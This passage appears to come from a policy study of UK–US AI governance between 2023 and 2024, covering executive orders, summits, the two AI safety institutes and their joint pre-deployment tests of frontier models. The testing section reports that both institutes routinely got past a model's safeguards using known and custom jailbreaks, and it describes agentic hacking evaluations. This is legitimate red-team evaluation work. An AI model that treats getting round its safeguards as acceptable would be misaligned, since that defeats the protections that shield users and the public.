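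Owners of computing clusters also had to report them if their theoretical capacity in one data centre reached a threshold of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. At full speed, a cluster at the threshold would perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a million seconds, or just under twelve days. Real clusters run well below their theoretical speed, so a training run with that many operations would take longer, but officials would know which buildings could house one.

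Biden also ordered rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks. The rules relied on a different law, which covers economic emergencies. The order's text made no exception for friendly countries, so a cloud company could have had to report a British start-up to the American government for renting its computers to train such a model.

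Biden's use of the Defense Production Act was controversial. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre in Virginia, argued that he had exceeded his authority. It said that the act defines national defence narrowly and that earlier presidents had used it for concrete shortages and production crises, while Biden was using it to regulate an industry. In the order, Biden justified the reports as a way to ensure the continuous availability of safe and reliable AI, including for defence. Asking for information is a mild use of an act that can also compel a factory to change what it makes, but Mercatus objected to the purpose, and there it had a reasonable argument. The reporting duty also depended on a presidential order, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025.

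### A wide American agenda and a narrow British one

The reporting duty takes up about one page of the 39-page order. Biden set out eight principles, and only the first was mainly about safety and security. The others covered innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI and American leadership abroad.

Biden asked for a study of AI's effects on the labour market and for guidance to employers on job losses, working conditions and surveillance. The labour secretary was to make clear that employers who monitor staff with AI must still pay them for all the hours they work. The attorney general had a year to report on AI in criminal justice, including its use in sentencing, bail, police surveillance, crime forecasting and prison management. Other officials were to address discrimination in hiring, welfare benefits, mortgages and tenant screening.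 To protect consumers, Biden promised to enforce existing law and add safeguards against fraud, bias and breaches of privacy, especially in fields such as health care, finance and housing.

Biden's order also addressed catastrophic risks. Besides the reporting duty, it set up screening for companies that sell synthetic DNA and told agencies that fund biological research to require their grantees to buy from firms that screen. An attacker who learned from a model how to make a pathogen would still need the ingredients.

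The British guide has no counterpart to the American sections on workers and civil rights. It advises companies to test models for bias and to study effects on jobs and democracy, but only as part of a frontier lab's safety policy. Ministers had left discrimination and consumer protection to existing regulators in the March white paper, and the autumn documents were about the most capable models. Even so, the British government's newest work on AI in October 2023 concentrated on a handful of companies, which were the subject of only one part of the American programme for the whole economy. Britain had made that part of the American agenda the centre of its own.

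| | Biden's order | British guide |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding duty to report | None |
| Models covered | Those above a compute threshold, until officials set other conditions | The most capable general models, with no number |
| What a company tells the government before training | Plans and security measures | Plans, compute, data and reasons why the risk is acceptable |
| Workers and civil rights | Long sections with deadlines for departments | A few suggested tests and research topics |

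British officials suggested that, before training a model, a company should describe the model, its data and the maximum compute to the government, and justify the training run. American law was less demanding and only required a company to report what it was doing. But Britain had no power to collect even the basic facts. The American reports went to the American government, so British officials who wanted the same information had to ask for it.

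Within three days of each other, both governments therefore called for companies to report large training runs. Neither needed to get the idea from the other. The British had raised it in their March white paper, when they asked the public about using compute as a measure, and *Frontier AI Regulation* had suggested both registration and a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in July. Biden could apply an existing law to companies in his own country, whereas Sunak had ruled out early legislation and most of the companies were American.

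In the order, Biden also openly tried to spread American policy, telling the secretary of state to encourage allies to support voluntary commitments "similar to those that United States companies have made". Britain had published its guide three days earlier, so this instruction can't have caused it. American diplomats may already have been making the same case, though, as the White House had promised in July to work with allies on an international code of conduct. Political scientists who study borrowing between governments would call this persuasion, and the October texts contain no sign of anything stronger.

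### How well the companies kept their promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough check of the American commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 smaller ones and looked for public evidence that each company had met them by the end of 2024. The study covered the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. Two researchers separately scored every item as met or not met. They agreed about three-quarters of the time and resolved their disagreements with their colleagues.

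The average was 53 per cent. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and those that signed in September averaged 45 per cent.

| Company | Share of items met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon | 67% |
| Meta | 67% |
| Inflection | 37% |
| Apple (signed in 2024) | 13% |

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero and none met every item. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 per cent in their summary and 22.9 per cent in their results. The lower figure must be right, since only five companies scored at all and each met at most two of the three items, so the average across all 16 can't exceed 21 per cent. Companies averaged 34 per cent on rewarding people who report flaws. They averaged 92 per cent on marking AI output, but half of them made no sound or pictures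 and met the commitment by default. The other half averaged 84 per cent.

The researchers credited only OpenAI and Anthropic with sharing private information with the government, because both had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. They were also the only two companies whose published tests covered every danger listed in the July commitments. No company convinced the researchers that it was helping citizens understand AI.

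These scores measure what companies disclosed. A lab with excellent security might keep quiet about it to avoid helping thieves, and would then score zero. Apart from reports on new models, the companies had not promised to publish any evidence. Some commitments were also worded too vaguely to score with confidence. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

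A high score doesn't show that the promises changed anything either. By its own account, OpenAI had invited outside experts to test GPT-4 for risks involving weapons, hacking and self-replication before releasing it in March 2023. One of the testers, the Alignment Research Center, found early versions ineffective at copying themselves. OpenAI had also published two reports on new systems before signing in July. Several of the commitments described what the leading labs already did, which may be why they signed so readily. The commitments could still have made it more embarrassing for the labs to drop these practices.

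Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* reached a similar conclusion a year after the signing, when she asked the first seven companies what they had done. All but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of her article, she found more progress on testing, watermarks and safety research than on information sharing, reporting of flaws by outsiders and public reports.

The British request produced even fewer commitments that companies could break, because most of the policies they published described current practice and plans. Some plans were specific enough to check. In its October 2023 policy, OpenAI told the British government that it was developing its Preparedness Framework, and it published the framework that December, according to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025). The October policy also repeated a plan to devote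 a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by June 2023 to controlling AI much smarter than people, through a team with a four-year goal. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024.

Responsible capability scaling has lasted better. By December 2025, after further commitments at a summit in Seoul, METR counted twelve companies with published policies of this kind. They included six of the seven companies Donelan had asked in 2023, all except Inflection.

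## The Bletchley Park summit and the charge of industry influence, November 2023

On 1 and 2 November 2023 about 150 politicians, executives, researchers and campaigners met at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre north of London. Rishi Sunak (2023) had set out his aims for the meeting a week earlier in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*. He promised to push for the first international statement on the nature of AI's risks, proposed an expert panel inspired by the one that assesses climate science, and hoped that governments and companies would work together to check models before release.

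### A declaration and a plan for testing

Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed on a statement on the first day. In the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they wrote that the most powerful models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also mentioned "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a machine might not do what people want. The declaration doesn't use the words "extinction" or "existential".

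The strongest adjective, "catastrophic", came from British officials. Two weeks before the summit, Fortune (2023) carried a report that they had put the phrase "catastrophic harm" in a draft and that Sunak was pressing other countries to accept it. The same draft gave developers of "unusually powerful and potentially dangerous" AI a particularly strong responsibility for safety. By November, "dangerous" had become "harmful" and the sentence had gained a reference to safety testing, but the rest was almost unchanged.

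The countries, including the United States, also adopted Britain's definition of frontier AI, two days after President Biden had used a different term in his executive order. British officials had based that definition on the labs' own, so a statement that China endorsed contained a phrase very close to the companies'. The countries even agreed to consider the importance of a "pro-innovation" approach, a term from the title of Britain's white paper. This shared wording doesn't prove deep agreement, because the host of a summit usually writes the first draft, and countries could sign easily when the declaration created no legal duties.

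On the second day, ten countries, the European Union, the leading American labs, Mistral of France and Google DeepMind met in a smaller group to discuss testing. China was absent. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes the result as an agreement on "state-led testing of the next generation of models before they are released". The text the group approved, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is weaker. In it, governments "plan, depending on their circumstances" to invest in testing, and it sets no deadline and no penalty for a company that refuses.

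Each government also accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders tested the models "developed within their countries". This gave the United States the first claim on testing most of the models that worried Sunak, including those from OpenAI and Anthropic. Britain still had a smaller role, because governments would plan to share results, when they could do so safely, with countries where people would use a model, and those countries remained responsible for protecting their own citizens.

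According to the UK government, several participants said that the voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law. Others suggested that governments might treat a model as dangerous until it was shown to be safe, or test models early in training. The participants left these ideas for the next summits, in South Korea and France.

### Two institutes in one week

Sunak announced Britain's AI Safety Institute in his speech on 26 October and called it the world's first. In London on 1 November, Kamala Harris announced an American institute with the same name, and the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, told the summit about it that day. Britain formally launched its institute on 2 November by turning the Frontier AI Taskforce into a permanent body.

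The British announced their AI Safety Institute six days before the Americans announced theirs, which suggests that the Americans copied them. The name had already been circulating for some weeks. Computing's *Government trying to formalise AI risks before November summit* reported in October that the *Guardian* had seen a draft agenda for the summit that mentioned an "AI Safety Institute", which would help national security agencies evaluate frontier models. The British government played the idea down at the time.

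But a British official told reporters that the Americans had informed Britain of their plans months before, and that the two sides had timed the announcement to coincide with the summit, according to Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023). Officials have good reason to play down an awkward week, but this account is easier to believe because it weakened Britain's claim to have thought of the idea first. The two governments had probably discussed the idea well before either announced it, and no published document shows who raised it.

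Existing offices in each country shaped its AI safety institute more than the other country's design did. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the British institute the job of testing advanced models itself, and its first staff were the researchers Ian Hogarth had recruited to the Taskforce. Harris's officials put the American institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has written technical standards for generations. According to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), the institute would turn NIST's existing guide to managing AI risk into practical tools and tests, and write guidance for regulators on watermarks, privacy and algorithmic discrimination. The US Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden, Department of Commerce to Establish U.S* (2023) linked the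 institute to the duties Biden's order had just given the department.

| | British institute | American institute |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 26 October 2023 | 1 November 2023 |
| Place in government | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, part of the Commerce Department |
| Leaders | Ian Hogarth stayed as chair; the chief executive's job was still to be filled | Elizabeth Kelly, director, and Elham Tabassi, chief technology officer, both named later |
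| First staff | The Taskforce's research team | NIST, with help from outside experts |
| Money | The Taskforce's initial £100 million, then its 2024–25 funding repeated every year to the end of the decade, if still needed | $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year |
| Main work | Tests of advanced models, and research | Standards, guidance and benchmarks, as well as tests |

The American appointments are from NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, and the American budget is from Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025), which adds that Congress cut NIST's overall budget by more than a tenth in the same year. The British figure of £100 million may overstate spending on safety, because ministers had originally meant much of it for spreading AI in public services, and Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce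 to become an institute*, reported that this work stayed with the department. The gap was still large. The Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024) ranked the American institute's announced funding below that of Britain, the European Union, Canada and Singapore. Both advocacy groups were campaigning for a bigger American budget, but the ranking is hard to reconcile with the idea that Britain was following Washington. Britain was spending far more, although its AI industry attracted less than a tenth of the investment that America's did.

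In her foreword to the British institute's founding paper, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, quoted an English forerunner, the Bletchley codebreaker I. J. Good, who wrote, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." Good was a natural choice for a launch at Bletchley Park, so the quotation is only slight evidence of where her officials had got their ideas.

### Harris asks for the full spectrum

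Harris (2023) gave her speech, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, at the American embassy in London on the summit's first afternoon. She began by granting Sunak's point that AI might help somebody launch enormous cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and said these profound threats called for global action. But if a faulty algorithm throws an old man off his health plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked sexual pictures, and about a young father in prison because facial recognition picked out the wrong man. She concluded that AI safety had to cover the "full spectrum" of risk.

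This was a planned attempt to redefine "safety." A note from the vice president's office lists defining AI safety as one of the speech's three goals (American Presidency Project, 2023). Harris also left out the danger that most distinguished Sunak's agenda. He had warned that people might lose control of a superintelligent machine, though he called this unlikely and told the public not to lose sleep over it. Both of her examples of existential threats involved people misusing AI.

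Harris uses "existential" in two senses. A wrongful conviction can ruin a life, but a court can overturn it and the police can stop using the software. Researchers who worry about extinction give it priority because nobody would be left to correct the mistake. Harris could fairly answer that the father is in prison now, while the extinction may never come. Neither point settles the practical question of how a government should divide its staff and money.

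The two leaders also disagreed about remedies. Harris called the companies' voluntary promises a first step. She said that without regulation and strong oversight, some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers and democracy, and she asked Congress to legislate. Sunak had said a week earlier that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and his AI minister, Jonathan Berry, confirmed that the government planned no AI bill in the coming parliamentary session.

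The distance between them is smaller in the documents. When Sunak announced the British institute, he included bias and misinformation in its work, and its founding paper made effects on society one of four priorities for early tests, alongside misuse, weak safeguards and loss of control. In the declaration, the countries called fairness, privacy, bias and human rights "critically important", in a paragraph placed before the one on frontier models. GZERO Media's *OK, Doomer* (2023) correctly judged that Biden's order did more about immediate problems than the declaration did, because the order gave instructions to government departments. It also quoted Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and a leading campaigner on extinction risk, who thought people with his concerns should support those who warn of immediate harms, because both want safety standards.

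Many journalists treated the speech as an ambush. A Politico report opened with "Kamala just showed Rishi who’s boss", and the Tech Oversight Project (2024), an American campaign group, later reposted it with approval. MacAskill and Coulter (2023), in *US Vice President Harris calls for action on 'full spectrum' of AI*, found British executives and lawmakers who suspected Washington of trying to overshadow the summit. Bloomberg wrote that the Americans were reluctant to let Britain lead, and quoted Raimondo as saying "we will compete as nations". Yet the open irritation in these reports was mostly British. Anand Menon, who runs a British think tank, called the timing of the American announcements insensitive, while officials of both governments denied any quarrel. The Americans seem more competitive and pleased with the publicity than annoyed by Sunak's plans.

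This counts heavily against the view that Britain took its framing from Washington. The American vice president flew to London and publicly disputed Britain's emphasis on catastrophic risks, which on that view her own government had supplied. She accepted that these risks were real, so Britain and America shared the concern but ranked it differently.

### The charge against Sunak's agenda

Two days before the summit, more than a hundred organisations wrote to Sunak, calling it "a missed opportunity". Connected by Data, a British campaign group, organised the letter with the Open Rights Group and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Connected by Data, 2023) reports that the signatories thought the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. The letter's central accusation,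 quoted by UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions, was that the meeting was too concerned with the remote risks of frontier systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". Kate Bell of the TUC said in the Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak* that the future of AI shouldn't belong only to "tech bros and politicians".

The signatories had a good case on access. The heads of the labs joined the small session on testing, and on the evening of 2 November Sunak interviewed Elon Musk on a London stage, days before Musk's AI company released its first model to a group of testers. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats that conversation as typical of a summit that put long-term risks first, though it also calls the summit a substantive contribution. Some civil society leaders did attend. ITPro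 Today named three people it expected to see there, including the researcher Deb Raji and Alondra Nelson, who used to run Biden's science office. An anonymous source told the publication that Harris's office had helped ensure civil society leaders were invited. If so, the American government was trying to dilute the companies' presence at a British event.

The companies' presence at the summit doesn't prove that they chose its subject. Sunak's speech of 26 October is better evidence of their influence. He said that when so many of the biggest developers warned of these risks, leaders had "a responsibility to take them seriously, and to act". The labs' warnings had clearly influenced him, and he accepted their account of the danger, but he rejected their claim to be adequate judges of it. He said in the same speech that governments should not rely on the labs "marking their own homework",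 and he justified the new institute on that ground.

In 2025 the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, made a broader version of the charge. It argues that talk of existential risk drew attention away from enforcing existing law against companies, and that concern about such risks then tied governments more closely to the industry, because nearly all the resulting safety work was voluntary and led by companies. As evidence that companies helped to set the standards of both countries' safety institutes, it cites agreements with Scale AI, Anthropic and OpenAI. But those agreements were all with the American institute, and the earliest dates from August 2024. They can't show who chose the subject of the British summit the year before, though they may show where cooperation with the labs led in America.

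Critics also point to effective altruist funders. Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn had paid for much of the research on catastrophic risk at Oxford and Cambridge, which gave ministers experts to consult. AI Now mentions "broad philanthropic" interest in the subject, but does not trace any British decision to a grant. Harris had philanthropic backing too. She announced in London that ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Open Society, had committed more than $200 million to AI work that served her administration's priorities, such as workers' rights and the prevention of discrimination. If donors' money discredits Sunak's emphasis on catastrophic risk, it should discredit her emphasis as well. It is more sensible to conclude that donors gave both arguments more prominence and politicians picked the one they preferred.

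Sunak had his own reasons to please the companies. Critics told ITPro Today that he was courting them while the British economy was weak, and Sunak himself promised that leadership in safe AI would bring jobs and investment. A government that wants OpenAI to open an office in London will avoid deterring it, even if OpenAI asks for nothing. This domestic motive explains the lack of legislation at least as well as lobbying does.

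### What the critics' opponents can answer

Many people who shared Sunak's concern had no product to sell. The countries at the summit backed a report on the state of the science, and Britain asked Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian academic who had signed both open letters that spring, to lead the writing. Attending countries would nominate an advisory panel, and the report would contain no policy recommendations. Geoffrey Hinton had given up a job at Google before he spoke out. Bengio's and Hinton's involvement makes it hard to dismiss the worry as marketing. A critic can reply that ministers picked their scientists, and that a less worried government would have picked a less worried chairman. That is a fair objection, but it would apply equally if ministers had picked a sceptic.

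The summit also left Britain with its own institute for testing AI models. Until then, as the UK government pointed out, most evaluations of the best models took place inside the companies, and no outsider could verify the results. Some tests require secret knowledge about weapons, which only a state can supply. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* (2023) counts the permanent institute and the testing agreement among the summit's main results. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Inflection welcomed the institute.

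The companies' enthusiasm is easier to understand given the institute's limited powers. It could examine their models, but it was not a regulator, would not certify any model as safe, and had no say over releases. This supports a narrower charge than the one in the letter: Sunak chose a remedy the labs could accept, whoever had persuaded him of the danger.

The labs did not all welcome scrutiny, either. Nick Clegg of Meta, who according to Dunn had complained in private about the government's focus on safety, used his public welcome to call for work on AI's current problems as well as risks from "technology that does not yet exist". Sunak said on 26 October that the companies had already trusted Britain with privileged access to their models. A week later his officials described this as a pledge to give the Taskforce access, and wrote that they would "seek" the same for the institute. The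 clearest resistance came in 2024, when California considered SB 1047, a bill to make the largest developers document and review the safety of their most advanced models. AI Now recounts that much of the industry fought it. OpenAI lobbied against it fifteen months after Sam Altman had told Congress that regulation was essential, and Anthropic first opposed it and then gave it guarded support. AI Now takes this as proof that the companies' earlier concern was shallow. The resistance also suggests that legal duties to disclose were a real burden to them, and Britain had imposed none in November 2023.

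## The 2024 memorandum and joint testing of models

At the Bletchley Park summit Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, promised a formal partnership between the two countries' new AI safety institutes. She and Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, signed the agreement in America on 1 April 2024. In *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*, she called it the culmination of that promise and said she expected more partnerships to follow. The agreement took effect immediately, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*.

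### Five things the institutes intended to do

British officials published a short note on the memorandum the next day, the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024). Two weeks later Donelan gave MPs almost the same list in a written statement, the UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024). The institutes intended to:

1. Develop a shared approach to model evaluations, including the methods, the computing infrastructure and the procedures. Without one, two testers can examine the same model and get results that nobody can compare.
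2. Carry out at least one joint test on a "publicly accessible model". Anyone can already use such a model, so the institutes needed no company's permission.
3. Work together on research, both to learn more about frontier models and to "facilitate sociotechnical policy alignment". "Sociotechnical" means taking account of the people and institutions around a technology as well as the technology itself.
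4. Explore exchanges of staff.
5. Share information "across the breadth of their activities", as far as national law and contracts allow.

The governments also committed themselves to similar partnerships with other countries, and intended to work with them on international standards for testing frontier AI.

British officials wrote that the partners would keep looking for new ways to collaborate, "with a view to increasing alignment over time". Similarities between British and American tests after April 2024 are therefore partly the planned result of an agreement, and aren't evidence that one country quietly copied the other.

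Both sides contributed to the note's wording. The phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy development and use" comes from the title of President Biden's executive order, while "frontier AI" was the term Britain had brought to Bletchley. The two governments still differed in emphasis after the signing. In the American announcement, Raimondo promised work on the "full spectrum of risks", the expression Kamala Harris had used in London to widen the meaning of safety. Donelan, quoted in the same announcement, spoke only of the technology's risks in general.

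The memorandum has very little legal force. Nearly every item in the British note concerns what the partners "intend" to do, a verb governments use to avoid creating legal duties. Neither institute could sue the other for withholding a result, and a later minister could let the partnership lapse without repealing a law.

The note contains no budget or deadlines. It doesn't specify how dangerous a model would have to be before either government acted, or what that government would do then. It places no duty on any company, and the promised joint test did not involve an unreleased model. The reference to contracts also matters, because if a lab gives one institute early access on condition of secrecy, that institute may be unable to tell its partner what it found, whatever the two governments have signed.

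Neither government included the memorandum itself in its announcement. The British government describes its note as a summary of "key elements", so the full text may contain details that outsiders can't check, such as how to handle secret material.

The arrangement was early but not exclusive. Science|Business (2024) reported that the European Commission would set out its own cooperation with the American institute within days. It also quoted a Norwegian technology executive who feared that the major regions would drift into separate approaches.

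### Inspect, a British export

A shared approach to evaluations requires software that both sides can run, and Britain already had some. On 10 May 2024 its institute released Inspect, a software library for testing AI models, under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. Each test in Inspect has a set of tasks, a procedure for attempting them, and a method of scoring the answers. A tester can run the same tasks on a different model, or send the files to a colleague abroad, who can run nearly the same test. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists Inspect's ready-made parts for writing prompts, giving a model tools, holding long conversations and having one model grade another.

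In the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), Donelan presented the release of Inspect as proof of British leadership. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was more modest and credited the example of open-source projects such as GPT-NeoX, OLMo and Pythia, which are mostly American. He hoped other safety institutes would build on Inspect.

That autumn, staff at the American institute rebuilt two sets of tests to run on Inspect: Cybench, a public collection of hacking challenges developed at Stanford University, and a set of machine-learning tasks. In Dolowitz and Marsh's terms for borrowing between governments, the Americans had taken an instrument from Britain, but not a goal or an institution.

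The American use of Inspect is a clear example of alignment, because the Americans named the software in their own technical reports. But it is a small one, because Inspect is free and can be used without taking a view on which dangers matter. An official who dismissed the risk of human extinction could still use it to test for biased answers.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

Neither the memorandum nor Inspect gave the institutes access to models before release. The main labs had agreed at Bletchley to allow such testing, but in late April 2024 Politico reported that three of the four major developers had yet to give Britain the agreed access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) is more positive but does not necessarily contradict Politico's account. In it, Hogarth wrote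 that his team had tested one frontier model before its release and that the leading companies were showing "real engagement".

Britain and South Korea held a second AI summit on 21 and 22 May and secured new voluntary commitments from 16 companies. Each would publish a safety framework explaining how it measured the severe risks of its frontier models and the threshold at which it would consider a risk "intolerable" unless reduced. If a company couldn't keep a risk below that threshold, it would, in the words of the UK government, "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Companies were to take advice on the thresholds, including from their home governments as appropriate, and publish their frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

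In Seoul, companies promised responsible capability scaling, which British officials had only suggested to a handful of labs in October 2023. The companies included China's Zhipu, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, France's Mistral and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that the British and South Korean governments announced these promises, whereas the White House had collected those of July 2023. Britain was thus spreading an approach it had picked up from the labs and the researchers around them.

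More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). METR puts the eventual total at 20 companies. Twelve had published a framework by December 2025, ten of them from the original 16. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its own devices.

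A majority therefore kept the promise to publish, including all the largest American labs. The promise to stop is much harder to check, and impossible to check for a company that has published no threshold. As under the British guide of 2023, each company judges its own risks, so it could in principle never find one intolerable.

### How America got access

In June 2024 Anthropic gave Britain the first version of its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to test before release. The British institute tested it and passed the results to its American partner under the memorandum, according to Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. Hersey (2024), in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, called the disclosure rare and understood that only Anthropic and Google DeepMind had so far given Britain models.

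So for at least one important American model, the American institute learned the results of government tests from Britain. It had no agreement of its own with a lab until 29 August, when it announced memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic. The memoranda set out how it would receive major new models before and after release, and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described them as not legally binding.

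Britain wasn't a party to these agreements, but the American institute planned to advise both companies on safety improvements "in close collaboration with its partners at the U.K. AI Safety Institute", according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. NIST presented the work as building on Biden's executive order and the voluntary commitments of 2023. Neither had required companies to give unreleased models to a government tester, so the August agreements brought American practice closer to what Britain had sought since Bletchley.

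### The test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The first unreleased model the institutes tested jointly was an upgraded version of the same Claude model, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. Before the launch, the institutes had access to it for a limited period and gave Anthropic their first findings. They published the results on 19 November, four weeks after the launch.

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in four areas: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the safeguards meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Each institute chose and ran its own tests, so "joint" overstates how closely they worked together. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes the tests as "separate but complementary", and *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024), by the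 news service MLex, calls them parallel. But the institutes agreed on how to present uncertainty, discussed each other's methods and findings, and wrote a single technical report.

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report that they first ran each test on practice tasks, read the results and fixed anything that unfairly held the model back, such as a confusing prompt. Then they ran the full set. In many tests the model worked as an agent, meaning that it could use software tools over many steps. The testers' program sends the model the task, a list of tools and a record of everything done so far. The model replies with a command. The program runs it on a sealed-off virtual computer, adds the outcome to the record and sends the updated record back to the model. This continues until the model finishes or reaches its limit, which was 100 messages in the American hacking tests.

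Most of the hacking tasks were "capture the flag" challenges, in which the contestant has to break into a computer system and find a hidden random string of characters. The British institute used 47 of these. Its own experts and contractors had written 32 of them privately, so that the model was less likely to have seen the answers in training. Reviewers graded the tasks by the skill they required, such as that of an "apprentice" with one to three years of professional experience. The American institute used the 40 public challenges of Cybench.

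Both institutes gave the model ten attempts at each hacking task and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. This suits the danger, because a burglar who tries ten doors only needs one to open. It also makes the scores look high. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in ten is:

1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 65 per cent

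The table gives the main scores from this test and from the test of OpenAI's o1 a month later. Both tests compared the new model with earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the o1 test also included the upgraded Claude for comparison.

| Tasks | Tester | Upgraded Claude | Best comparison | o1 | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
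| Hacking, technical non-expert level | Britain | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking, apprentice level | Britain | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models | US | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | Britain | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | Britain | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

For the machine-learning tasks, 0 per cent means the model made no improvement and 100 per cent means it matched the best human entry. The other rows are success rates.

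It would be easy to read too much into these differences. On the American hacking challenges Claude appears slightly worse than its best rival, and on the British apprentice tasks it appears rather better. But 32.5 per cent of 40 challenges is 13, and 35 per cent is 14. There were 14 apprentice tasks, of which Claude solved five and the older version four. Each headline difference was a single task. The institutes expressed their uncertainty as a standard error, the spread of the task scores divided by the square root of the number of tasks:

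standard error = s / √N

For Claude, this is about 7 percentage points on the American challenges and 13 on the British apprentice tasks, larger in both cases than the difference. The institutes warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error.

The British testers also intervened manually to find out how much help Claude needed. On an apprentice task that involved tampering with website cookies, Claude sometimes suggested the right weakness to attack, but it couldn't write a working attack even when a tester gave it the correct strategy and part of the code. This result is more useful to an official assessing the danger than another percentage would be, because it shows where an amateur relying on the model would have got stuck.

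Only the American biology results are public. The American institute gave Claude multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory work and compared its answers with those of human experts. Claude did significantly worse than the experts on laboratory protocols, cloning DNA and reading scientific figures. It did about as well on reading tables, and slightly better on DNA and protein sequences once it had software tools. The institute deliberately tested ordinary research skills and left out knowledge of biological weapons. Britain withheld its biology findings without giving a reason. It may have done so because its tests were more closely related to weapons.

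Both institutes found the safeguards weak. The American institute got round them in most cases using publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into answering a forbidden request. The British institute added jailbreaks of its own and routinely succeeded. The institutes noted in their summary that Britain and the United States have different ideas of what counts as a harmful request, so even full agreement on method would not have produced a common standard of safety.

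The two institutes strongly cautioned against treating the results as a judgement on whether the model was safe or fit for release. They noted that they had tuned their agents to suit Claude, which might put the comparison models at a disadvantage. They also warned that users with more time and money would probably get better performance from the model and find better ways to defeat its safeguards.

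### The test of o1

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, and the institutes published their results on 18 December. They tested three areas this time and left out safeguards, possibly because the version they received lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public one.

The division of work was much the same, except that the Americans brought in specialists from other parts of their government. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the hacking tests, and the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. The hacking specialists read records of the model's attempts and gave their opinion on how realistic the challenges were.

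The institutes concluded that o1 was mostly on a par with existing models. Its clearest advantage was on the American hacking challenges, where it solved 18 of 40, including every challenge the comparison models had solved and three cryptography challenges that none of them had. In both tests, however, no model solved a challenge that had taken the fastest human team longer than 75 minutes.

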